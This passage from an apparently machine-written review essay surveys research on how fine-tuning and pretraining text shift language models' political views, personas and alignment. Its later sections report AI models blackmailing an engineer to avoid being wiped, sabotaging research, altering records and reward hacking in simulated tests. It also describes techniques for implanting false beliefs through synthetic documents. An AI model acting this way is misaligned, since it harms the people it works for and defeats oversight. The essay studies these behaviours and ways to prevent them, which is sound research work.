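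Woodruff tested an extreme case in a January 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum. He used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A classifier labelled nearly all of the rewrites politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on the rewrites, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test. Mixing in an equal amount of Wallace's original text reduced but did not remove the effect.

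The test is weak because a model that has only become more agreeable also scores as more authoritarian. Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, which the LessWrong page *Subliminal Learning* describes as one model picking up traits from another model's output, even though the text never mentions them. Here GPT-4o-mini wrote the text while imitating Trump. Having people write the imitation would rule out subliminal learning, and replacing the questionnaire with open questions would address the effect of agreeableness.

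Owen Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* shows that non-political training data can easily shift a model's politics. As the previous section reported, fine-tuning models to support coastal or southern American teams did not produce the expected liberal and conservative models. But both models moved far from the starting model, and in similar ways. Both became more supportive of abortion and of the right to bear arms. When asked to rate their support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, both sometimes answered 1, while the starting model almost always answered 9.

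Each dataset had fewer than 100 examples, all asking "What's your favorite sports team?" and answered with a team's name. Terry suggests that the models may have learned simply to express opinions, since the starting model usually denied having any. The models also became less coherent. One of the southern model's explanations for its score of 1 out of 9 was that marriage equality is a basic human right, and another was that the answer should have been 9. The coastal model's results make it very unlikely that the southern model's low scores for gay marriage reflect southern conservatism, an explanation that might have seemed plausible had Terry trained only the southern model.

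Graham and colleagues' two musical-taste models pass this test, since the country-fan model moved right and the hip-hop-fan model moved left. Their answers contained far more than a name, including remarks about decent lyrics and musical tradition, which gave the model more to associate with politics.

In one other case, the training data is associated with a historical period instead of a party. Terry describes an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave as if it came from the nineteenth century on other subjects too, even though the names contain no opinions.

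### Limiting the spread

A standard precaution is to mix ordinary material into the special dataset. Graham and colleagues retrained the two slanted economics models after adding 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks to the 200 economics answers. The left-leaning model's average shift shrank by about half, from +0.20 to +0.10, but the model still differed significantly from GPT-4.1 in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02, and the model still differed significantly only on the environment and on science and technology.

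They suggest that the right-leaning training was working against GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, so its effect weakened more when generic answers were mixed in. Tone may also have contributed, because the generic answers were written in the style of a helpful assistant and so diluted the academic prose as well as the economics. Academic prose alone seems to push this model to the right.

Weaker training is another option, but it comes at a cost. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five small chat models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. Writing *p*_in for the rate on the training subject and *p*_out for the rate on another subject, they found that

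$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Take α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, which are invented values. A model that gives unsafe advice in half its answers on medicine would then give it in 31% of its answers on home repairs. If the first figure rose to 84%, the second would rise to 54%.

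For each pair of subjects, models of different families and sizes fell roughly on the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread of the behaviour only by making the model learn it less well. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers reduced the slope β, which allowed strong learning with less spread, but for flattery it made almost no difference. Nobody has tested whether political slant behaves more like unsafe advice or flattery, although Gemma's smaller shifts after shorter training fit the general pattern.

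### An inferred identity

Graham and colleagues propose that the model infers an identity from the training answers and applies it to other subjects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, the easiest way to make right-leaning economics answers more probable is to make the assistant more like the people who write them. The loss is computed only on the economics answers, so it doesn't prevent the change from affecting answers about prisons or marriage.

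A model could in principle learn to be conservative about economics alone, rather than conservative in general. But according to research on emergent misalignment cited in *Follow the Gradient*, a broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, achieves a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. To reach the narrow solution, the model must also learn not to apply its new conservatism to other subjects.

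A similar effect occurs with psychological beliefs. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained on a person's reactions to events chose the belief behind those reactions 19 to 22 percentage points more often than models trained on neutral text. Across five kinds of question not used in training, a single underlying pattern explained the changes just as well as five separate patterns did.

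If Graham and colleagues' models have acquired identities, though, "left-wing" and "right-wing" don't describe them well. The classical-music snob model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). The right-leaning economics model accepted racist claims in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. The pseudoscientific food model accepted almost any challenge to mainstream opinion, from the left or the right. The identities look more like characters, such as a contrarian professor or a wellness influencer, whose opinions only partly divide along left-right lines. The right-leaning model's high score on hard-left prompts also fits a professor who will argue any case better than it fits a loyal conservative.

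Graham and colleagues gave the models 160 choices between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The right-trained models chose right, clockwise and starboard more often than the left-trained ones, but the two groups didn't differ in choosing between east and west. A conservative character would have no reason to prefer starboard, so the more likely cause is an association between the political and directional meanings of the word "right". This suggests that some of the spread comes from links between words rather than from inference about the author.

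Researchers also disagree about how the character changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to represent different characters, as well as shift the assistant towards a bad one. As part of its evidence, it reports that a model trained on insecure code had fewer effective directions (roughly, independent ways for its internal activity to vary) than the original model or a control trained on secure code, especially in the final layers. Graham and colleagues found that almost all of their models still solved arithmetic word problems as well as GPT-4.1, but a model could do that and still have become worse at representing different characters. Having the economics models play a socialist, a libertarian and a centrist would test this directly.

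Graham and colleagues found that the effects of training on economics answers spread further when the answers were academic than when they were in GPT-4.1's usual ChatGPT tone. The opposite might be expected by analogy with *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), in which researchers trained models in a role set by the prompt, such as "Competitor". New behaviour spread more widely beyond the role if they had first made the model's answers in that role more like its default answers. Both results could hold, because one experiment changed a role in the prompt and the other changed the style of the answers. The academic answers may also have changed the model more because they were less like what it already wrote.

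Graham and colleagues leave open whether a single identity causes the shifts on all topics. Answering that requires measurements inside the network. For example, Zhang and colleagues studied neurons that affect every political topic, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links a "toxic persona" in the network to training on incorrect advice.

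## Adopted position or imitation: five-position models and evidence from inside the network

A model that argues for conservative policies after fine-tuning may do so by default, or it may have learned to play a conservative when the prompt calls for it. A left–right score can't distinguish the two, because a skilful imitation of a conservative gets the same score. For a finer test, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained three small models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, to take five American political positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right.

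Neighbouring positions share many goals and differ mainly in how readily they compromise. In the paper's examples, the progressive left would ban fossil fuels immediately, while the left wing would move to renewable energy over a decade. A model that had only picked up one side's slogans shouldn't be able to reproduce that difference. The conference version of the paper asks the question in its title, *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*

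### Training data for five positions

Paschalides and colleagues collected about 250,000 statements by 447 politicians from OnTheIssues.org, a website that records American politicians' views. They then sorted the politicians with a method from GovTrack, a site that follows Congress. It starts with a table *P*, in which each entry counts how often one member co-sponsored another member's bills. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as

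$$P=U\,S\,V^{T},$$

which breaks it into simple patterns in order of importance. The strongest pattern mostly reflects how active members are. The next one tends to separate left from right, and a member's place in it gives an ideology score from 0 to 1. A clustering program divided these scores into five groups.

The groups reflect whose bills politicians support, not whether they prefer gradual or immediate reform. A progressive-left senator and a left-wing one may have said much the same about renewable energy, and then a model can't learn the difference from their statements. Politicians also change their minds. The site's entries on abortion show Joe Biden opposing federal funding in 2007 and promising in 2024 to sign a law restoring *Roe v. Wade*.

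The models trained on four tasks:

1. Answering questions. GPT-4o turned the statements into first-person opinions and wrote a neutral question for each. The positions had between 2,093 examples (centre) and 6,843 (progressive left).
2. Completing manifestos. The model filled gaps in sentences from the Democratic or Republican manifesto. GPT-4o wrote the centrist sentences.
3. Ranking statements. The model received five statements on one issue, one from each position, and put them in order of agreement. Each position had about 1,300 examples.
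4. Understanding bills. The model listed the subjects of 3,264 bills. The correct answers came from the Congressional Research Service and were the same for every position, so this task taught the model about legislation but not about taking sides.

For the ranking task, a program searched for sets of statements with a high value of

$$\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,c(q_i,q_j),$$

where *c* is the estimated probability that two statements contradict each other. The weight *w* is −1 for neighbouring positions, and for any other pair it is the number of steps between them. A contradiction between the progressive left and the conservative right can add up to 4 points, while one between neighbours subtracts up to 1. The program therefore favoured sets in which neighbours agree, which gave the models little practice at telling them apart.

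Training had two stages. Training on the question, manifesto and bill tasks first produced a left, a centre and a right model. Further training on the question and ranking tasks then turned the left model into the progressive-left and left-wing models, and the right model into the right-wing and conservative-right models. The two models on each side therefore started the second stage with identical weights, which is another reason to expect them to be similar.

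### Results for distant and neighbouring positions

Paschalides and colleagues compared the starting model with the position named in its prompt, the fine-tuned model without the position named, and the fine-tuned model with the position named.

In the ranking test, the models ordered sets of statements that the researchers had kept out of training. The measure of agreement between two models is Spearman's correlation, which for five statements simplifies to

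$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{20},$$

where *d* is the difference between the ranks that the two models give a statement. If they disagree only about which of two statements comes first and which second, ρ is 0.9. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. With both fine-tuning and a named position, the progressive-left and conservative-right versions of Mistral had a correlation of −0.61, so they mostly disagreed.

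The paper's figures for neighbouring positions conflict, so this test can't settle whether fine-tuning separated them. The correlation between the fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing versions of Phi-2 is 0.45 in the main text but 0.32 in the appendix. For Llama-3, the same pair becomes slightly more alike after fine-tuning in the main text, but in the appendix their correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.51.

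The questionnaires give a clearer picture. The table shows the size of the gap between the average scores of two positions.

| Positions compared | Questionnaire | Prompting alone | Fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left, centre | Political Compass | 2.44 | 7.38 |
| Progressive left, conservative right | Political Coordinates | 4.2 (not significant) | 28.5 |
| Progressive left, left wing | Political Compass | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) |
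| Right wing, conservative right | Political Compass | 0.44 (not significant) | 1.88 (not significant) |

Fine-tuning clearly separated distant positions, but the gap between the two extremes on Political Coordinates was 28.5, only about a seventh of the scale, which runs from −100 to 100. The gaps between neighbouring positions also grew, which Paschalides and colleagues count as an improvement, but these gaps could easily be due to chance. Naming the position as well as fine-tuning didn't help, and on Political Coordinates it made the right-wing and conservative-right models swap places.

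The voting test is about decisions. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers calculated an ideology score from its choices in the same way as for the politicians. They then compared it with the politicians in the target group:

$$z=\frac{\text{model's score}-\text{politicians' average}}{\text{politicians' standard deviation}}.$$

The paper's stated rule is that a model matches its group if *z* is between −1 and 1. By that rule, prompting alone produced a match in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and position, fine-tuning alone in 7, and both together in 9. The paper's results table has ticks for 8, 13 and 12 combinations respectively, which is more favourable to fine-tuning. The ticks seem to follow a looser rule that accepts any score within roughly the middle 95% of the group's politicians.

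The average absolute value of *z* over the five positions also summarises the results. A smaller average means the model voted more like the politicians it was meant to represent.

| Model | Prompting alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Mistral | 1.35 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3 | 1.67 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning helped Mistral and Llama-3 but made Phi-2 worse. It also made Llama-3 vote almost identically as a progressive-left and a left-wing politician, two roles it had distinguished with prompting alone. The real politicians in these groups averaged 0.114 and 0.246. Llama-3 scored 0.111 and 0.222 with prompting alone, and 0.263 and 0.277 after fine-tuning.

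The prompt for each bill also named the sponsor's party. A model could therefore get a plausible score by supporting one party's bills and rejecting the other's, regardless of their content. Removing the party would show whether the model's answers depended on what the bills would do.

### A prompt that demands an ideology

Every training example began with the same system message, a text that sets a model's general behaviour. The message described the model as "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology" from which it must never deviate, but did not name the ideology. The only test answer printed in the paper, from the conservative-right Phi-2, comes after the same message. So "fine-tuning alone" seems to mean that the prompt did not name the ideology, although it still included an instruction to have one.

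The gaps between positions still hold, because all five models received the same message. The difference between the progressive-left and conservative-right models' answers must therefore come from the training. But the models had seen that message precede thousands of partisan answers and may have learned to treat it as a cue. Without it, they might answer much as they did before training, which would mean they had learned a role and kept their old default.

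Running the fine-tuned models again without the message would be enough to test this, but Paschalides and colleagues report no such run. They also don't report how the starting models answered with no position named, so readers can't tell how far the answers for each position moved from those of the starting model.

The printed answer shows a change in stance but little change in character. Asked about greater social acceptance of transgender people, the conservative-right Phi-2 chose "somewhat bad for society" and cited the traditional understanding of gender. It also called for respect for everyone and described the issue as complex. The answer reads more like a cautious assistant with conservative opinions than like the rigid position the researchers defined, though this is only one answer.

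### How far a persona prompt moves a model

Asking a model to play a role is imitation by design, so it is a useful comparison. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested seven chat models on the Political Compass Test, with each model answering as 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism. Answers from each of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the test's political map, compared with 37% to 49% for the three models with 70 billion or more.

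Most of the answers stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. Personas connected with history tended to fall to the left of a model's average, and those connected with business to the right. Some persona descriptions mentioned politics, so occupation alone may not explain the difference.

The researchers then added a political label to every description. The table gives the range of average shifts across models. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

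| Label | Model size | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-authoritarian | 7–8 billion | +1.42 to +4.52 | +1.36 to +3.71 |
| Right-authoritarian | 70 billion or more | +4.67 to +5.55 | +6.87 to +7.18 |
| Left-libertarian | 7–8 billion | −0.74 to +2.83 | −1.25 to −0.40 |
| Left-libertarian | 70 billion or more | −1.77 to −0.90 | −2.35 to −1.89 |

The left-libertarian label had less effect on the large models, probably because they started near that corner. It moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. The small models may have responded more to "libertarian", which Americans often use for supporters of free markets, than to "left".

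In the large models, a two-word label moved the social score by about 7 points, close to the 7.38-point gap that Paschalides and colleagues produced by fine-tuning. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a shift from a baseline and the second is a gap between two trained positions. But a model can change its score this much without having adopted a position.

These results also limit how widely Paschalides and colleagues' finding that explicit prompts add little applies. They describe their starting models as pre-trained models without task-specific fine-tuning. Such models are often poor at following instructions, which may be why prompting alone did badly in their study. Prompting would have done much better with a large chat model.

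### Tests of depth

On Marks, Lindsey and Olah's account in the previous section, a chat model's ordinary assistant is itself a character, so a model that adopts a position is still playing one. It is more useful to distinguish a change in the default character from an extra role that needs a cue. If the default has changed, the position should show up in tasks that don't ask about it, survive a challenge, and affect the model's reasoning.

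Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built tests like these for facts. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. Some were believable, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a rival tour. Others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

They compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents from a world in which the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used completion training. The third method, which edited specific associations inside the network, did poorly throughout.

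One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the models would use it without being asked about it, the researchers requested code for a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Models that had the claim in their prompt and models fine-tuned on documents both used it in such tasks. Applying a position consistently therefore does not rule out role-play, since the prompted models also did so.

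When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. Some fine-tuned models tried to persuade their opponent, though they gave up the most absurd claims more easily. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

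Slocum and colleagues also let a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, with almost no effect on the implanted claims. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice and still chose 450°F. This is weaker evidence of deep belief than it looks, because the model rarely reversed any conclusion it reached early in its reasoning, true or false, possibly because it does not routinely check its own beliefs.

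Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts, and that values or connected systems of belief may behave differently. A false claim about cakes competes with a correct answer that the model has already learned, but the question of whether taxes are too high has no such answer. A model that abandons its trained position in a political argument may therefore be returning to its old stance or just agreeing with the user.

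A debate test for the five-position models would need a control, a similar model trained on non-political text, to show how easily such a model can be argued out of a position. The test would also have to omit the "unwavering" message, because a model told never to deviate may hold its position only to follow that instruction. A sensible scoring rule would not count conceding a wrong statistic as abandoning the position.

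The training text may also matter. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents generalised better than paraphrases of a single description. Paschalides and colleagues' question-and-answer data consisted of politicians' opinions, most of them short and without supporting reasons. Documents that describe how the economy works from a progressive or conservative point of view might produce a position the model can use and defend, but neither study tested this.

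### Evidence from inside the network

Measurements inside the network might show whether a model represents a position as its own. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the correct facts as false, except when the claims were the most absurd. But it did so for both fine-tuned and prompted models, and the prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged, so passing this probe is poor evidence of a lasting belief.

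A stricter probe tested for any consistent difference between true statements and implanted falsehoods. The researchers used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and implanted 20 true and 20 false claims at once. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from document training, including all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that style.

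Political opinions are harder to probe because there is no agreed set of true ones to train a probe on. Asghari and Nenno instead searched the hidden representations of language models for two frames from the linguist George Lakoff, "strict father" and "nurturing parent", which treat the nation as a family in need of discipline or of care. They found individual dimensions (single numbers among the many that represent a token) that correlated strongly with the presence of these frames.

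The classifier used only 117 texts, 39 for each frame and 39 others, with a fifth held back for testing. With so few texts, a dimension could correlate with a frame mainly because of words such as "father" and "punishment". Even a perfect detector would show only that the model can tell the frames apart. A model that can write in both frames on request presumably represents both, whichever one it uses by default.

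Finding out which it favours requires measuring how training changes those representations. One way is to compute a persona vector, a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The basic calculation is

$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{with trait}}-\bar{h}_{\text{without trait}},$$

where each *h̄* is the average activation over answers that show the trait or lack it. Suppose that researchers computed *v* from the starting model while it played a progressive and then a conservative. They could then give the fine-tuned models ordinary requests, with no system message, and measure how far along *v* their activations lay. A shift that appeared only with the "unwavering" message would point to a role, and one that appeared without it to a changed default. The vector would also pick up any tone or vocabulary that went with the trait, so the two sets of answers should match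 in style.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) claims that comparing activations before and after training can also reveal what a model was trained on. Such traces could help an auditor discover that somebody had fine-tuned a model on partisan text. They wouldn't show how deeply the model held the position, because training a model to play a role changes its weights too. A trace may also just mean that the subject is unusually prominent in the model. Slocum and colleagues had to mix in ordinary web pages and tag the generated documents to stop their models from bringing up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

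These methods only observe the network, but researchers have to change a component to find out whether it affects the output. Zhang and colleagues did this by activation patching, using the "general political neurons" described in an earlier section. They ran a right-leaning fine-tuned model on a question, recorded the activations of those neurons, and inserted the recorded values into the starting model while it answered the same question. In the four models they tested, the answers generally moved to the right across topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic.

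This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry much of what the fine-tuning changed, but it is less clear that this part of the change is political. Most of the neurons were in the network's last layers, close to where it produces words, and the earlier doubts about hedging and the slanted test prompt also apply to patching.

Experiments on narrative form have used tighter controls. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that are often easier to interpret than single neurons. They looked for features that were more active when a text was more like a story, with characters, a sequence of events and an imaginable world. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 1,211, about 0.1% of the total.

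When they switched these features off, the model became worse at predicting text, especially story-like text. The correlation between the damage and how story-like a text was came to 0.84, compared with 0.04 when they switched off the same number of random features. The model also wrote less story-like text and became worse at choosing the right ending for a story, without a comparable loss on elementary science questions. The match with literary theory was only partial, since the features linked to world-building did not affect world-building in particular.

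These features concern whether a text tells a story rather than whom the story blames, so they are not direct evidence about ideology. But the same design would work for a frame. Researchers could switch off the features associated with the "strict father" frame in a conservative fine-tuned model and ask it about crime, using random features and questions about cookery as controls. If the model's answers still favoured long prison sentences but no longer justified them by the need for discipline, its frame and its stance would depend on at least partly different components.

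## Training on stories about what AI systems are like

The frames discussed so far are about the world outside the model, for example who is to blame for high rents or crime. Training text can also frame the model itself, by presenting AI systems as loyal, dangerous or conscious. Chat models are trained to identify as AI assistants, so training text about AI could affect how they behave.

### The self-fulfilling hypothesis and its critics

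Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) proposes that training a model to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Some online writers call this "hyperstition". AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rejects the worry but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that if a model's training data is full of stories about superintelligences that kill everyone, a text that casts the model as a superintelligence may naturally continue with it killing everyone. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem may get much worse once models class themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written far more negatively about such systems.

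Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the question. Turner himself says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum essay, accepts that models learn to predict characters and that some of their bad behaviour is role-play. But it doubts that stories matter much for the most dangerous systems, because a very capable AI with almost any goal could work out that power would help it reach that goal without having read about Skynet. The essay also argues that if science fiction did make models dangerous, the company that trained a model on it would be responsible, not the novelists. In the comments on Turner's essay, readers worried that people would use the idea to dismiss anyone who warns about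 AI, and doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of words of training text.

One claim is that text about AI has some influence on how models act. A stronger claim is that stories about evil AI are a main cause of the misbehaviour researchers have seen. Most of the evidence below concerns the weaker claim.

Training on such text could also change the stories a model writes, what it says about itself, and how it acts. Suppose a company plans to replace the AI system that runs its warehouse. If a user asks for a short story about this, the retrained model might have the system secretly copy itself to another server. If the user asks how the model would feel about being replaced, it might answer that it would resist. And if the model is running a simulated warehouse, it might delete its replacement's files. The change in stories is close to guaranteed after completion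 training, but safety researchers are most concerned about the change in actions. The two are hard to separate because the simulated warehouse is also fictional, and a model that deletes the files may only be continuing what it takes to be a story.

### Good and bad AI in the pretraining data

In the comments on Turner's essay, one reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on pessimistic documents about AI to see whether it became worse. Another thought similar evidence already existed and wanted to know whether the effect would persist if the documents were scattered through ordinary pretraining data.

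Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the text. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens, or 1%, of synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents. AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

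Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from AI safety articles and textbooks. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents for each question based on an article. They generated none for the textbook questions, so they could use those to test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

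They also tried adding the synthetic documents only at the end, as half of a further billion tokens of training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rate after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, with a prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after chat training |
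|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The documents about good AI had a large effect, including on questions without matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions from the same sort of literature, so the two sets are similar.

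The evidence that *ordinary* text about AI does harm is weaker. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could therefore reflect how well the models handled the format. Guessing can't explain the 74% after late training on text about bad AI, so that result is better evidence that such text can make a model choose worse actions.

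After chat training, the model that had documents about bad AI throughout its pretraining data did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The harm lasted only when the documents about bad AI came late. They did only one run per condition, so the results may be partly due to chance.

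The practical benefit is uncertain too. Tice and colleagues gave the same test, with the same prompt, to three other open models of similar size. Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13% and OLMo 2 7B 8%. The last two did about as well as the model trained on documents about good AI. They had more training overall, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests 34% is an unusually poor result for a finished chat model.

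Other tests produced mixed results:

- Further training on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice material left the misalignment rates almost unchanged. Tice and colleagues had looked for the reversion towards earlier training that *Language Models Resist Alignment* describes, and did not find it.
- On a personality questionnaire, the documents had little effect on traits such as openness, and chat training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.
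- Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one that had read about good AI.
- The models that had read about good AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general ability tests.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* contrasts the failure to protect against emergent misalignment with a result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They studied models that became misaligned after learning to reward hack, or exploit loopholes in how a task is scored. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the wider misalignment. Changing what a particular act implies about the model may be more useful than telling it that AI systems are good.

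Choosing between two described actions is also closer to self-description than to action. A base model that picks the aligned option has only predicted what an AI assistant would do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies in simple scenarios because their models were too weak for realistic tasks that involve tools.

### Admirable fiction and explained reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports on Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in simulated tasks. In one task, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Other tasks tempted the model to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Because the model has to act in these tasks, they measure the third kind of result.

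The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks similar to the test. The next table gives its average rate of misaligned actions across the three tests after various kinds of training.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answer | About 30 million | 3% |
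| A larger set of the reasoned answers | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the model behaves well in every example. The main difference is that the answers in the third row discuss why. The researchers obtained those answers by temporarily adding an instruction about openness, honesty and respect for rules. Training on good behavior alone had surprisingly little effect, and a comparison using equal numbers of examples gave similar results.

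The advice in the last row was for human users facing their own problems, such as a security engineer wondering how much power to give automated defences. An AI model had rewritten each answer to follow the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Training on the answers without that rewriting gave a misalignment rate of 19%, barely below the 22% before training. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered far more than the subject.

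In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows the constitution. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then gave it ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

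Kutasov and colleagues also tested about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's inner life, such as how it set boundaries or handled criticism. Adding these to the constitution documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

These figures don't establish that explained reasoning works much better than fiction, because the experiments differed in other ways. One trained a finished chat model on the advice, while the other trained a base model on the fiction. The advice experiment had a starting rate of 22%, averaged over three tests, and the fiction experiment had a starting rate of 65% on blackmail alone. The amounts of text also differed. The fiction experiment had no control trained on stories of similar length without an admirable AI.

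The gains lasted through later training. The researchers trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the versions already trained on the constitution documents continued to do better than the one that hadn't been.

Self-description changed less consistently. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". They had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully identifying with it. Models that gave better answers to open questions about values tended to blackmail less, so the second and third kinds of result are at least related.

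Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues argue that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model was given a task with tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

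*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that also fit the evidence. The model may have taken the role of a resentful employee, as in many stories about human blackmailers, especially since the test planted such obvious material for blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many stories about good AI could have overwhelmed either tendency. One commenter replied that bad stories could still be the cause even if explained reasoning is the better cure, and that the success of the good stories shows that expectations from pretraining still affect a chat model.

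That reply supports the modest claim, but it doesn't show that evil AI characters in particular caused the behavior. To test that, researchers could pretrain one model without stories of AI villains and another without stories of human blackmailers, then give both the same email task.

Even a blackmail rate of zero would leave other kinds of misbehaviour untested. More recent case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe AI agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

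### Models trained to claim consciousness

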